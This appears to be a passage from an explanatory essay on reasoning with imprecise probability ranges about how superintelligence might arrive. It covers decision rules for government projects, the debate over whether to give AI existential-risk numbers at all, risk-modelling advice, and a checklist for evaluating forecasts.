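Critics object that a range of 0% to 100% is useless and, worse, that evidence may never narrow it. Suppose someone gives that range for the probability that recursive improvement will contribute most to superintelligence, then finds evidence that is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. A committee member who started at 1% moves to 3%, and one who started at 99% moves to 99.7%. But other members started arbitrarily close to 0% and 100% and barely move, so the range stays as wide as before. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. The same evidence would have narrowed a range of 20–80% to 43–92%.

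Walley accepted that nobody can learn from evidence if they start from complete ignorance. His own model also starts with a range of 0% to 100%, but the range narrows after a few marbles are drawn. Bradley explains that the priors that prevent learning are those that barely change with new evidence, as if they were already based on an enormous number of cases. Fixing *s* excludes them. This works for marbles, which people can draw repeatedly, but it doesn't help with the first occurrence of an event, which can't be repeated.

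The philosopher Susanna Rinard gives a more useful answer, that a range of 0% to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief. Anyone who has followed AI research knows enough to reject a 0.1% chance of a gradual arrival, and probably a 99.9% chance too. The range should come from judgements people can argue about, such as the 0.3 and the 0.9. Its reliability, like that of Dung's bounds on the probability of doom, depends on the guesses used to set it.

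### Two decisions

A range of 30% to 90% for a gradual arrival makes a sudden one 10% to 70% likely. A government might be considering two projects that would help only if the arrival is sudden. An emergency plan costs $10 million, and a reserve computing centre costs $45 million. Each would prevent $150 million of damage, with no overlap between the two. The table shows each project's expected benefit minus its cost.

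| Chance of a sudden arrival | Emergency plan | Computing centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$5 million | −$30 million |
| 40% | +$50 million | +$15 million |
| 70% | +$95 million | +$60 million |

The emergency plan is worth buying as long as the chance of a sudden arrival is at least about 7%. Officials whose estimates range from 10% to 70% can therefore all approve it without settling their disagreement.

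The computing centre breaks even at 30%, which is inside the range. A government given only the single estimate of 40% would build it without seeing how easily a different estimate could reverse that decision. With the range, it could look for evidence on whether the chance is above or below 30%, or start with a smaller centre that it could expand later. If it must decide now, it also needs a rule for choosing under disagreement, which the range doesn't provide. Judging each option by its worst expected result favours doing nothing, since the centre might lose $30 million. Minimising the largest possible regret favours building, because wrongly refusing could cost $60 million and wrongly building only $30 million.

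The philosopher Adam Elga raised a further problem with ranges, which involves sequences of choices. In a version of his example, one project loses $10 million if superintelligence arrives gradually and gains $15 million if it arrives suddenly, and another does the reverse. If the probability of a sudden arrival is given as a range of 0% to 100%, each project has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range, so rejecting each one seems permissible. But rejecting both gives up a certain profit of $5 million. Elga concluded that people should have precise probabilities, though he later acknowledged that some rules for making decisions with ranges forbid rejecting both projects. In practice, a government can address the problem by considering related projects together, which makes the certain profit obvious.

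### Giving no number

Some people think forecasters should not give a number. Keynes wrote in 1921 that judgement cannot put a numerical value on every probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to people who disagree. They don't object to forecasts of AI existential risk as research or for private decisions.

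In their view, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in three ways. One is to cite past cases, but extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. Another is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. They illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and Holmes calculates a two-thirds chance of catching him. Counting works for Holmes because he knows that the jewel is in exactly one bust and that the thief will search them all. Forecasters have no theory of AI that gives them similar knowledge about pathways.

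That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%.

Track records can't settle who is right about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, we would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without the track record revealing it.

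The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend would describe current systems anyway, not the future ones people are worried about.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus but was writing in a personal capacity. A summary posted under the piece says that probabilities aid accountability, because people can check who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones, whose outcomes are known soon enough to score the forecasts, so the two sides partly agree on accountability.

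Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay made two criticisms that seem fair. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, and pointed out that they confidently say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, although they also say nobody can estimate that risk reliably.

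Their argument is strongest against using a number nobody can explain to justify a burdensome restriction. Part of it doesn't apply to the speed of arrival, because a gradual arrival isn't a one-in-a-million event. But estimates of speed also lack a reference class and a theory, so a government shouldn't restrict anyone based on a 50% obtained by counting headings. Withholding the number is reasonable when the range is close to 0% to 100%, or when the decision would be the same anyway, as with the emergency plan. Withholding it doesn't help with the computing centre, because officials will judge the likelihood whether or not they write it down.

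### Using models of pathways in decisions

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests some uses for a model even when nobody trusts its final number. The report covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways of losing control of AI, so its pathways lead from an AI system's abilities to a specific harm rather than to superintelligence. Much of its advice applies to both kinds of pathway.

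They find that building a model is useful even before anyone adds probabilities, because it exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and steps that many routes share. They also expect the field to need several models. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the interventions in the same order, and for many decisions the ranking matters more than the exact estimates. But agreement is reassuring only if the models are really different, and models from four forecasters who all start from DeepMind's headings are not four independent checks.

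Jackson and colleagues report that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can help to compare safeguards, but declaring a system safe requires an upper bound. A fraction of pathways isn't even a lower bound, since including an omitted pathway could raise or lower the gradual share.

They also warn against adding detail that the evidence can't support. Five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45. Most models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Small changes in the assumptions can produce large changes in the results, and nobody can check the models against catastrophes that haven't happened. The workshop's partial remedies include testing how sensitive the result is to each input, checking single steps with experiments, and recording every assumption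 so that somebody can revise it when new evidence arrives. A forecaster who counts pathways could record assumptions this way with almost no extra work.

### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. **The claim.** Look for a measure, a threshold and a date. If two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the prediction came true, the percentage doesn't mean much yet.
2. **The list.** Find out who wrote it, and whether they already knew what it would be used to predict. Check whether two entries could both be true and what happens to pathways nobody has described.
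3. **The weights.** If they are equal, ask what evidence makes any two of the pathways equally likely. If they aren't, ask what the forecaster knew that justified the difference.
4. **The dependence between pathways.** Ask what happens to the result if the pathways succeed or fail together, and what happens if they are independent. An estimate that multiplies or adds probabilities without mentioning this has probably assumed an answer.
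5. **At least two other divisions.** Split the broadest entry on one side, then do the same on the other side, and recalculate each time. If the results fall on both sides of the point where the decision changes, the original figure can't settle the decision.
6. **The evidence that would move it.** Ask the forecaster to name a possible finding and say in advance how far it would shift the estimate. A forecaster who says that AI doing most AI research would cut the chance of a gradual arrival from 60% to 45% has given other people something to check.
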